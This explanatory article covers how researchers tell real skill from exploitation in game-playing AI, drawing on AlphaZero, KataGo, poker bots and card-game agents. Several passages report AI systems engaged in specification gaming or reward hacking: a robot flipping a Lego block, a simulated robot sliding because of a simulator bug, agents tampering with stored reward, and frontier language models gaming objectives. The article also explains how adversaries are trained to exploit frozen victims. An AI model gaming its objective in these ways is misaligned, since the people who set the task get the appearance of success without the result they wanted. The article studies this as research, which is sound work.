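# Beating a game-playing AI or breaking its predictions: how evaluators tell competitive skill from exploitation

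## What is the difference between outplaying an opponent and making it miscalculate?

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. The strongest agents of the past decade learned most of their skill by playing enormous numbers of games and adjusting to the results. Researchers usually compare agents by having them play each other and counting wins.

A count of wins doesn't show why one agent beat another. The winner may play the game better, or it may have found a kind of position that this particular opponent misjudges and steer every game into it. A better player will probably beat other opponents too, whereas one that relies on a single opponent's misjudgement may lose to everybody else. The opponent it beats may still be stronger than any human in ordinary games. Evaluators therefore need to know which kind of win it was to judge how good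 either agent is.

### How a trained game player works

The textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes a design that goes back to the earliest days of computer chess. A search function simulates the look-ahead that human players do in their heads, and an evaluation function scores how good each position is. Chess programmers long wrote the evaluation function by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that replaced the handwritten evaluation function with a neural network and learned everything but the rules from its own games.

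The network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value prediction. The policy gives a probability for every legal move, which the agent uses to pick its next move. The value prediction estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). In a game without draws, a value of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning.

The program combines the network with search. Before each move, it tries out likely moves and replies, and applies the network to the resulting positions. It averages the resulting values and plays the move it explored most often. Programmers call the number of positions examined "visits". More visits generally lead to stronger play, because looking ahead corrects some, but not all, of the network's first estimates. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined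 70 million. AlphaZero could examine fewer because its network directed the search towards promising moves. But if the network wrongly rates a good move as unpromising, the search will explore it less.

The agent learns through self-play, taking both sides of each game. After each game, the training procedure shifts the value prediction towards the actual result and the policy towards the moves that the search preferred. David Wu, who wrote the Go program KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* why this improves the agent. The network plays better with search than without it, so it can always learn from a somewhat stronger version of itself, without an outside opponent.

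### Specification gaming on both sides of the board

An agent learns to score well on the objective it is given, which is rarely exactly what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for behaviour that meets the stated objective but not its purpose. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to turn the red block upside down instead. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier language model tested did this at least some of the time in most of the eight settings, which ranged from sales to coding.

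In a contest between two agents this can happen in the training of either one.

An adversary is an agent that learns only to defeat one particular opponent, the victim, using legal moves. The victim usually stays fixed while the adversary trains. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for simulated robot games. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finishing line and a second humanoid tries to block it. An ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner played badly in response. When the researchers hid the adversary by feeding the runner a constant, normal-looking position for its opponent, the runner won 99% of games, so the adversary's body was hardly obstructing it.

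Against a victim that never changes, the two-player game becomes a one-player problem in which the victim's responses are part of the environment. The adversary is rewarded only for winning, so it has no need to learn blocking. Whether the result counts as specification gaming depends on what the experimenter wanted. Gleave and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and found them, but someone who wanted a good blocker would have been disappointed. The adversaries that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained against KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* are similar, since they beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lose to amateurs.

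The victim's training has a similar gap. Self-play rewards an agent for beating copies of itself, but its designer wants it to play well against anyone. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, and in self-play the copies are most of that environment. An agent can fully satisfy this specification without learning to handle positions that its copies do not create.

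In *Updates and a New Run*, a 2019 Jane Street blog post, Wu reported that the Go programs of the time, including KataGo, almost completely failed at a famous composed problem from a 1713 collection. The shapes in the problem hardly ever appear in ordinary games. Wu then trained KataGo for one more week, starting about 70% of its practice games from the problem or its variations. Afterwards, KataGo handled the problem well enough to suggest new moves in the main line. The learning method could therefore handle such positions, but the earlier training had lacked them.

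A comparison in *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, November 2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained agents for the card game Exploding Kittens using two recipes that differed only in whether they required a minimum share of practice games against fixed outside opponents instead of earlier copies of the learner. Two language models scored 14.8% against the agents trained without the minimum and 7.3% against those trained with it. But the agents trained with the minimum did worse against other trained agents, finishing 17.7th on average in a playoff of twenty, while those trained without it averaged 14th. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent trained against its own copies learns to beat players that resemble it. That explanation is untested, and the size of the effect is uncertain because each recipe was run with only one random seed. Adding an outside opponent may not solve the problem by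 itself. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of another card game, suggests that a single deterministic opponent may keep leading the learner through the same few parts of the game.

An agent has narrow competence if it plays well in the situations it met in training but fails in legal situations outside them. Calling this specification gaming stretches the term a little. A self-play agent with this weakness does fit the definition that Krakovna and colleagues give. Under the two-part test of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, though, the agent has taken no unintended action, since it fails only because it never practiced those situations.

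### Four kinds of win

Imagine two chess programs, Drover and Wren. Drover has beaten every human it has played, and Wren, a new program, beats Drover in 90 games out of 100. Wren could have got this score in four ways.

Wren may be the better player, spotting threats earlier and playing endings more accurately. It would then do well against any strong opponent, and Drover would have to get better at chess to catch up.

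Or Wren may have an exploit, a repeatable way of winning that depends on a specific error by its opponent. Suppose Drover's bishop takes an undefended pawn near the corner whenever it can, even when a single pawn move will then permanently trap the bishop. Wren offers the pawn in every game, using only legal moves. Club players don't take the pawn, and they beat Wren easily.

Wren may owe its wins to the wording of the rules. To avoid long games, the organisers award any game still going at move 80 to the side with more material, which makes the game slightly different from the chess they wanted to test. Wren wins one pawn, locks the position and shuffles its pieces until move 80, in positions that any strong player would call drawn.

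Finally, Wren may have interfered with the software by sending a garbled move that crashed Drover, which the server recorded as a forfeit. Krakovna and colleagues report a similar case outside board games. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because of a bug in the simulator. They also warn of agents that tamper with the stored reward.

A loophole in the rules or a crashed program can usually be identified from evidence outside the play, in the rule book or the server log. Outplaying an opponent and exploiting its weaknesses leave no such evidence. Both consist of legal moves in the intended game, and in both the loser makes a mistake somewhere.

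### Why a mistake by the loser proves little

Players can make errors without being exploited, and chess has an exact definition of error to check this against. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) starts from the fact that every chess position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly: a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Game theorists call this result the minimax value. An error is a move that makes this value worse for the player who chose it.

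Silver and colleagues report a common belief that perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, the loser of a chess game has made at least one error, however well the winner played. In Go, the AlphaZero framework allows only wins and losses, so one side has a won game from the first move and can lose only by making an error. The other side starts in a lost position, which no move can make worse, so it can lose without making an error. Apart from that exception, the loser of every decisive game has made an error, so an evaluator who finds one learns almost nothing about how the winner won.

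Looking for especially bad errors is of limited help, because exact values exist only for simple enough positions. Anderson and colleagues worked with chess endings of at most six pieces, and the largest tables they mention cover seven. For other positions, evaluators have to rely on another program's estimates. Even on a small Go board, it is hard to separate the probably optimal moves from the probably losing ones, according to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*. Researchers therefore use thresholds. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), for example, defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by ten percentage points or more. Such a threshold is practical, but it will miss the decisive error if the estimates come from a program that shares the loser's blind spot.

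Trying to induce errors doesn't distinguish exploitation from skill either, because good players do it too. Anderson and colleagues mention speculative play, in which a player with two moves that both keep the draw picks the one after which the opponent is more likely to err. A grandmaster who leads a nervous opponent into complicated positions is playing well by anybody's standard. The boundary between outplaying and exploiting is blurred in places, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge a similar blur in their own subject. They place Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol in 2016, on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block, and they know of no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

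### Systematic miscalculation

The pattern of an agent's errors is more useful to look at. A systematic miscalculation is a prediction error that a competent player would avoid and that recurs in a recognisable class of positions, which an opponent can steer the game towards.

Requiring the error to recur excludes accidents. If Drover loses its bishop in the corner only once, in one muddled game, Wren can't plan around the mistake. Steering matters because a weakness that no opponent can bring about does little harm. Steering also takes more than strange behaviour. In the blocking game of Gleave and colleagues, opponents that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of the time, so the successful adversary had found particular strange behaviour that worked. But in a simulated penalty shoot-out, the same opponents won between 30% and 50% of games, which suggests that some victims fail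 without much steering.

The requirement about the competent player is the most open to dispute. It sets aside errors that come from the difficulty of the game itself, because an opponent who wins by reaching a position that defeats everybody has found something deep. But ratings alone can't establish which players should be able to handle a position. Anderson and colleagues found several common chess endings in which higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. In the podcast conversation that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that groups of stones that loop back on themselves, which KataGo and other Go programs misjudge, can also fool people at first. People usually understand once somebody explains the idea, while a network needs a great many examples. A fair reading of the requirement is that players of ordinary strength who know the idea get the position right. Drover's corner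 pawn easily meets it. An agent's exploitability is the total that a perfect opponent could gain from its errors, beyond what perfect play would concede.

### Calibration

A good value prediction can still be wrong in a single game. Predictions should be judged by their calibration, which is how closely the predicted chances of winning match the actual win rates. Suppose Drover predicts a 70% chance of winning in each of 100 positions. If it wins 70 of those games, it is well calibrated at that level; if it wins 45, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. Wu remarks that a figure like 70% reflects uncertainty, because the evaluation of a solved position would be exact.

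Good calibration on the whole can conceal a bad hole. Suppose Drover predicts a 90% chance in 1,000 positions from its practice games and wins 900 of them. That looks perfect until someone sorts the positions:

| Positions | Number | Wins predicted | Wins achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 980 | 882 | 898 |
| Bishop shut in the corner | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Drover's slight underconfidence in ordinary positions cancels out its huge error in the rare ones. Opponents who don't know about the rare positions will reach them in about one game in fifty, so Drover's predictions will be accurate on average. Wren steers every game into those positions, and Drover then predicts 90 wins in 100 games but gets 10.

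Real programs' evaluations also depend on who is playing. Stockfish's documentation ties an evaluation of +1.0 to a 50% chance of winning. According to Stockfish's *WDL model*, the page for the tool that produces the conversion, this applies to games the program plays against itself, at move 32, under a particular time limit. The conversion also needs refitting as the program changes. A fit of 1 September 2026, recorded in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), used 109 million positions from about two million games, and under it an old evaluation of roughly 0.78 would become the new 1.0. Because these games were self-play, they don't establish that the 50% figure would hold against an opponent that plays like Wren.

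## Why can a weak strategy beat a strong player, and how is the weakness measured?

If Wren relies on the trapped bishop, it beats Drover in 90 games out of 100 and still loses to club players. Nothing in game theory guarantees that a player who beats Drover will also beat everyone Drover beats. A player can aim to do as well as possible against one known opponent or against the hardest opponent it could face, and the two aims can require very different play.

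### Equilibrium and best response

A strategy is a complete plan for a game. It gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for every situation a player may face. An agent's policy is therefore a strategy. A game is zero-sum if one player always loses whatever the other gains. Let u(A, B) be the first player's average earnings when she uses strategy A and her opponent uses strategy B. In a zero-sum game, the opponent earns −u(A, B) on average.

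Suppose the first player has to announce her strategy in advance. Her opponent will choose the reply that costs her most, so she should announce the strategy whose worst case is least bad. If he has to announce first instead, he should pick the strategy against which her best reply earns least. One might expect an advantage for whoever announces second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is none, as long as the players may randomise. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the result in this form:

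v = max over A of (min over B of u(A, B)) = min over B of (max over A of u(A, B))

The number v is the minimax value, already familiar from the definition of an error in chess.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, P for the first player and Q for the second, from which neither player can gain by switching alone:

u(A, Q) ≤ u(P, Q) ≤ u(P, B), for every A and every B

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who sticks to an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value on average, whatever the opponent does. The value is the player's average payoff when both players use equilibrium strategies. *Student of Games* (2021), which presents one learning method for both board games and poker, describes this guarantee as perfect defence.

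A best response to B is a strategy that earns the most against B. Exploitability compares that amount with the value:

exploitability(B) = (max over A of u(A, B)) − v

Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero, and all others have more. When a game treats both players alike, v is zero, and an agent's exploitability is the most an opponent can win from it per game on average. When the seats differ, as in poker, researchers usually average over both. The maximum covers every possible strategy, including ones that no sensible player would try, and it assumes an opponent who knows the exact probabilities B uses to choose its actions.

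### A lopsided player of rock-paper-scissors

Score rock-paper-scissors as one point for a win, minus one for a loss and nothing for a tie. In equilibrium both players choose each option a third of the time, and the value is zero. Now take a player who picks rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. An opponent has three pure replies:

| Reply | Wins | Loses | Earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|
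| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Any mixed reply earns a weighted average of these three amounts, so nothing does better than always paper. The rock-heavy player's exploitability is 0.25.

Always playing paper is a very weak strategy, though. An opponent who notices it will play scissors every time and win a point per game, so the strategy's exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player it beats. Nobody can beat the equilibrium player on average, but it scores only (0 + 0.25 − 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0 against the rock-heavy player, so it fails to take advantage of an obvious weakness.

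A best response is defined against one particular opponent, so it need not play well against anyone else, even if that opponent is good. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy earns zero on average against the equilibrium player, so always playing rock is a best response to perfect play. In a more complex game, a nearly perfect opponent will punish most bad moves, so a strategy must play well in the positions that arise to beat it. But if that opponent has one serious weakness, the best response may need to play well only until it reaches a position where it can exploit that weakness. An adversary trained against a frozen victim approximates a best response to that victim.

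### Cycles, and whether they shrink with skill

A third player picks scissors half the time and rock and paper 25% each. The rock-heavy player beats this one by 0.0625 points a game. The scissors-heavy player beats always paper by 0.25, and always paper beats the rock-heavy player by the same margin. Each player beats one of the others and loses to the other, a cycle that game theorists call non-transitive. No single rating per player can predict all the results in such a cycle. Wang and colleagues found one in Go, where their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

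That result surprised people partly because of a theory about where cycles occur. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argued that the games people enjoy share a shape, which resembles a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's general strength, and the width at each height represents the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to play so badly that you lose to nearly everything. It is wide in the middle, where there are many styles, each good against some and poor against others. It narrows again near the top because the strongest players win by skill, and style matters less.

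The theory rests partly on a proof and partly on sampling. The proof shows that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, the players split the board down the middle, and each fills its own half, which has 180 points, in an order that encodes an identity number. There are enough possible orders to transmit about 1,000 bits. Each player then looks up both numbers in an agreed table of winners, and the designated loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including one gigantic cycle. These strategies play Go badly, and Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the thick middle of the spinning top. The proof therefore establishes that cycles exist in huge numbers, but not that they become rarer among strong players.

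The researchers then sampled agents from nine real games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on a 3×3 board. For most games they built about 1,000 agents from standard search programs, varying how far ahead the programs searched and including some designed to lose. They played the agents against each other and sorted them into groups of similar strength. As predicted, the groups were largest at medium strength and smaller at both ends, although some cycling remained among the strongest agents, even in 3×3 Go. Some games that theorists had invented for study behaved differently. In Blotto, where each player divides a force among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as play improved.

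KataGo's defeat is hard to fit into the simplest version of the theory. In that version, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle then has to lie inside a single layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with the amateurs who beat its adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues don't expect real games to be layered so strictly. Their looser version requires only that a stronger group do at least as well as a weaker group when each side uses its best mixture of members, which allows unusual results between individual members.

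Except in StarCraft II, where the strategies came from a training system, the sampling also left out agents trained to beat a particular opponent and included only general-purpose players. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm set to beat certain opponents may find very weak strategies that succeed, and they mention the tricks that human players found against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Cycles may well become rare among strong players who are trying to play well, but an opponent whose only purpose is to beat one program can still search for a cycle.

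### Poker programs and the price of folding

Researchers can compute exploitability exactly for small games, and even for limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit version, where players can bet any number of chips, has about 10^160 decision points, which is too many to compute a full best response.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, got round this with a cheap substitute called local best response. The responder starts each hand by treating all private hands its opponent could hold as equally likely. Whenever the opponent acts, the responder looks up how probable that action would be with each of those hands, and uses Bayes' rule to revise its estimate. It then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. If there is no bet to match, a bet of size a is worth

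f × pot + (1 − f) × [w × (pot + a) − (1 − w) × a]

where f is the chance that the opponent folds and w is the chance of winning the hand if it doesn't. The formula pretends that nobody bets again afterwards. It's a crude way to play poker, but the responder reads the opponent's strategy exactly.

Lisý and Bowling tested local best response against four programs built for the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in 2016. Computer poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. In the matches among the top three programs of 2016, the winning margins were all below 24 of these units. Each of the four programs lost more than 3,180 to local best response.

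A player that immediately folds every hand loses 750, because it gives up the big blind half the time and the small blind, worth half as much, the other half. These programs would therefore have lost less than a quarter as much to the responder by folding every hand. Even a responder that only called or folded won between 407 and 1,048 from them.

Most of the programs' losses came from playing similar hands as if they were the same. Their builders had grouped these hands to make the game small enough to solve, while the responder didn't group hands at all. The responder won heavily even when it used only bet sizes that the programs were built to handle, so unfamiliar bets can't have been the main cause.

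The comparison with folding is limited, because folding loses 750 to every opponent that doesn't fold first, while Slumbot roughly broke even against the best programs of its day. The figures show that a program can hold its own in every match it plays and still be an extremely poor approximation of an equilibrium. The two measures also ranked programs differently. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but Act1 lost less to local best response than any other competition program in the test.

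### Why the measurements are lower bounds

Exploitability is the most that any strategy could win on average against the agent. A particular opponent's average winnings are therefore only a lower bound on exploitability, and a better attacker might win much more. If an attack fails, the agent may be robust, or the attacker may have been poor.

Slumbot is a good example because several attackers have tried to exploit it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called approximate best response, which freezes the agent under study and trains an opponent against it with a neural network and search, much as AlphaZero learns from its own games. Timbers and colleagues ran the method against a careful reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot.

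| Attacker | Allowed actions | Won from Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Local best response | Fold or call | 522 |
| Local best response | Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | 763 |
| Approximate best response | Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | 1,259 |
| Local best response, only calling in the first two rounds | Fold, call and 56 bet sizes | 3,763 |
| Local best response, only calling in the first two rounds | Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | 4,020 |

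The estimates differ almost eightfold for supposedly the same opponent. The local responder did far better when Lisý and Bowling stopped it from betting early, because looking only one step ahead led it to make large bets before it had learned much. Giving it more bet sizes in the later rounds made it do slightly worse, though the extra choice could not have hurt a perfect responder.

Lisý and Bowling also checked their method, local best response, on a player that always calls, whose exploitability they could work out by hand. Each side has 200 big blinds. The best reply is to wait until all the cards are out and bet everything whenever the chance of winning is above one half. That happens in half the hands, and the bet wins three times out of four, so the average gain is ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet from the start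 and 49 when it had to wait for the third round.

The bound can also be useless. One program in their study used exact card information and no grouping. Local best response lost 536 to it when limited to the few bet sizes the program had prepared for, while a full best response under the same restriction would have won 90. Testing only those bet sizes would have made the program look close to unbeatable. With more bet sizes, the same crude responder won 2,403 from it.

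Timbers and colleagues had more success checking their learned responder in small games, where it usually reached 95% or more of the exact figure. They also found that exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent would win, does not measure how hard a player's flaw is to find. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game with six cards, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a half-finished approximation to the equilibrium has an exploitability of 1.01. The two scores are practically equal, but the responder needed much more training to learn how to beat the second player.

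### A learned best response in Go

In Go, Timbers and colleagues compared two agents trained by the AlphaZero recipe. One learned its value prediction from the final results of games, and the other from its own predictions 25 steps later. The second agent won 76.75% of their head-to-head games, but the learned responder beat it in about 40% of games and beat the first agent in only about 20%. They concluded that the head-to-head winner was more exploitable, and that a developer who relied on direct matches might release the more vulnerable program.

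The warning is sensible, but these numbers don't support the ranking. Anybody can win half their games against an agent by running a copy of it, so a responder that wins 20% or 40% gives no useful lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The stronger agent was already a better response to the weaker one, winning 76.75% of their games. The two percentages measure how hard it was for this responder to learn to beat each agent with the training it received.

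Timbers and colleagues raised the responder's win rate to around 90% by training it first against AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, then with 10, 50, 100 and so on up to 800. Wang and colleagues, who break the results down by search budget, give 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that the 800-visit version played at least as well as a top-200 professional. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a 65% win rate averages 0.3 per game, so the agent's exploitability was at least 0.3. The KataGo adversary's win rate likewise gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability.

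### Two evenly matched card players

The clearest recent comparison comes from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI research. Players choose a deck of 30 cards, then battle with it. The strongest known agent, ByteRL, won the 2022 competition and plays without search.

In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked ByteRL in the battle stage. They trained a network to imitate ByteRL's moves, which won 42.4% of games, and then improved it through play against a frozen ByteRL. The attacker won 90.4% of games with 32 fixed sets of cards to draft from, but only 54.2% with 1,024 sets. With 1,024 sets, an attacker that skipped the imitation stage won 41.8%. Much of the decline from 32 to 1,024 sets probably reflects the attacker's difficulty in learning more situations, since a true best response would adapt to whatever cards it had. But ByteRL may also be somewhat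 harder to exploit with more sets, because an attacker that sees only a few can better guess the opponent's cards.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, built a rival agent that uses search. It guesses several possible sets of hidden cards, plays out its options in each and averages the results. Theorists call this unsound because it treats hidden information as if it were known and can go wrong even with unlimited computing time. The search might therefore win more games but also create new weaknesses for an exploiter to attack. Rubin tested this by repeating Haluška and Schmid's attack on both agents, again with 32 card sets, until the attackers stopped improving.

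| Agent under attack | Win rate against ByteRL | Trained attacker's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| ByteRL | about 50% | 90.1% |
| Search agent, 16 guesses | 50.5% | 61.9% |
| Search agent, 64 guesses | 56.6% | 69.3% |

The 16-guess agent and ByteRL look equally strong in direct play, but they are 28 points apart against a trained best responder. Of the two agents in the last two rows, the one that did better against ByteRL did worse against the attacker.

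The table's 50.5% and 61.9% come from closely related configurations of the search agent, not identical ones. In the direct games, Rubin used 64 guesses for both search agents and varied the assumptions about the opponent's deck. In the attacks, the agents had access to the deck. The 28-point gap is also a difference between two lower bounds. The attack was originally designed for ByteRL, and an attacker that used search might do better against the search agent. Still, 90.1% is firm evidence that ByteRL has a large weakness, which the near-even score in direct play did not reveal.

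### Is exploiting an opponent a skill?

Poker players would object that reading an opponent and punishing his mistakes is a large part of playing well. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that a session may last hundreds or thousands of hands against the same person, and that good players use the earlier hands to adjust. They have names for the types they look for, such as the maniac, who raises almost regardless of his cards, and the nit, who hardly ever plays a hand. Someone who takes the same safe line against both wins less than he could.

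Game theory supports the complaint. In *Best of Both Worlds* (2025), a paper on algorithms that try to combine safety with exploitation, minimax play won nothing from one plainly weak poker strategy. A standard learning algorithm profited from that strategy right away but steadily lost money to an opponent who played close to equilibrium. The paper's own algorithm started to exploit the weak player a little later but risked almost nothing.

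Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem, an agent that reads a record of all previous hands against its current opponent. They trained it against strong agents, earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. They then tested it in Leduc hold'em against flawed players it had faced in training and against new ones. They also ran the same agent with the record hidden, to see how much of its profit came from reading the opponent. The last column of the table shows the average amount a perfectly informed best responder would win from these players. All figures are in big blinds per hand.

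| Flawed opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, record hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Not met in training | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

The agent won only about half as much when it couldn't see the earlier hands. The gain from seeing them was as large against unfamiliar players as against familiar ones, so the agent had learned something more general than the habits of a few fixed opponents. A strategy of always playing paper can't adapt to opponents this way. However, all the test players in Leduc kept to a fixed strategy, and none tried to exploit the agent in return.

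Murgoci and colleagues also matched AlphaExploitem against an equilibrium strategy to check that it hadn't become a weak player itself. In Leduc it came close to breaking even, which rules out some kinds of bad play but not others. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even against equilibrium play, yet it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. In their data for Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the equilibrium strategy likewise won nothing on average from the maniac or the nit, although a best response would have won 0.25 a hand from either. Equilibrium play guarantees its user against losses but doesn't exploit many of the opponent's mistakes, so an agent can make those mistakes and still pass this test.

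A stronger check computes the best response to the exploiter. This matters because exploitation relies on a guess about the opponent, and *StratFormer* (2026), another study of agents that model their opponents, notes that a best response based on a wrong guess can itself be highly exploitable. Safe exploitation tries to limit this risk. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023) in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, its usual goal is to profit from an opponent's errors while still securing at least the value of the game on average. A looser version lets the exploiter risk a fixed amount.

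Rock-paper-scissors shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose the exploiter plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third. Against the rock-heavy player, this earns an average of ⅔ × 0.25 + ⅓ × 0 = ⅙ of a point per game. An opponent who knows the strategy can win at most ⅓ of a point per game on average. Compared with always playing paper, the exploiter keeps two thirds of the expected gain with only a third of the maximum expected loss.

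In larger games, researchers find such compromises with a restricted Nash response. They solve a modified game in which the opponent follows the suspected strategy with probability p and otherwise plays whatever reply hurts the player most. At p = 0 the solution is equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the suspected strategy. According to *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), the solution for each p in between is the most profitable reply to the suspected strategy among strategies whose exploitability stays under some limit.

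In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found that p = 0.5 secured 46% of the possible gain against one opponent in Leduc, with 6% of the exploitability of the full best response. Their agent starts from equilibrium play and departs from it only after the opponent's actions provide enough statistical evidence of a deviation. Before using a new strategy, the agent computes the full best response to it and discards the strategy if the possible loss exceeds a set budget. A wrong guess about the opponent can therefore reduce the agent's profit, but it can't push the average loss beyond the budget. In the same tests, an agent that mixed equilibrium play with a best response exceeded the budget by a factor of 13.6.

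This check requires a game small enough to compute an exact best response, which nobody can do for full no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini point out that players there have only an approximate equilibrium strategy to fall back on, and propose guaranteeing that strategy's worst-case result instead of the true value of the game.

Poker players are right that exploitation can be a skill, and AlphaExploitem has a fair amount of it. It can infer what sort of opponent it faces from the hands it has seen, even if it has never met that opponent before. An adversary trained against one frozen victim adapts only during training. If its opponent changes, it keeps playing the same way, even if that makes it lose.

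## How did a weak player learn to beat a superhuman Go program?

Wang and colleagues trained the best-known adversary of this kind against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary plays Go at about the level of a beginner, but it won almost every game by exploiting a weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues had chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had played tens of millions of games against itself, and any weakness that was easy to find should have made it lose some of those games and been trained away.

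### Capture, liberties and living groups

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a grid cross. The standard grid is 19 by 19, so it has 361 points. Stones of one colour form a group if they connect along the lines. The empty points directly next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player then counts the points that their stones occupy or surround, and the higher total wins. In these experiments, White received 6.5 extra points for moving second.

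A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it. Players usually make a group live by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes, inside it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but can't safely fill either while the other is open, because the last stone placed there would have no liberties. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes is normally dead. Strong players seldom bother to capture dead stones, since they expect to get those points anyway.

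Dead stones still occupy points, however, and so take liberties away from the group around them. If the surrounding group has no eyes, the two groups may end up in a race to capture each other. Suppose White needs eight moves to fill the liberties of a black group, and Black needs five moves to capture the white stones trapped inside it. Black is well ahead and can ignore White's first two moves. If Black also ignores the third, White plays a fourth and needs four more, while Black still needs five. Even with the next move, Black loses the race and the whole group.

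### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo's network stayed fixed throughout, and the adversary could play only legal moves. During training and play, the adversary could run KataGo's network on any position and get the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access.

The adversary began as a small, randomly initialized network. The researchers had ruled out starting from a copy of KataGo's network, and they thought a random start would also make the adversary more likely to find weaknesses than to become a slightly better KataGo. Training followed the AlphaZero method, except that the adversary played against KataGo instead of itself. It learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn, because learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

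They also had to change the search. A program that trains by self-play uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search used its own network for its own moves, but on KataGo's turns it ran KataGo's network and drew a reply from the resulting probabilities. The search could now find moves that were excellent against KataGo because it was unlikely to refute them, even if any decent player would.

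The prediction was imperfect because it used only the first output of KataGo's network, before any search. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that ran KataGo's full search for every predicted reply. This models KataGo exactly but multiplies the computation by the number of positions KataGo examines, so they didn't use it for the main training.

An adversary that starts with random settings loses every game against a strong KataGo and has little to learn from. It could still learn something from defeats because it used KataGo's training design, which also trains a network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end of the game. But it mainly needed easier opponents. The researchers therefore trained it against 11 old versions of KataGo's network published by the project, ordered from weak to strong and all playing without search. The adversary moved on to the next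 version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest, the researchers let that version search 2 positions per move and then repeatedly doubled the number, up to 131,072. For these later stages, they raised the required win rate to 75%.

An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo against that trick, then used the same training method against the patched version to produce the adversary described here.

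### A game with a ring

*Game analysis*, a page on the project's website, follows one game in which the adversary played White and KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. This adversary slightly predates the final version. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, analysed the moves.

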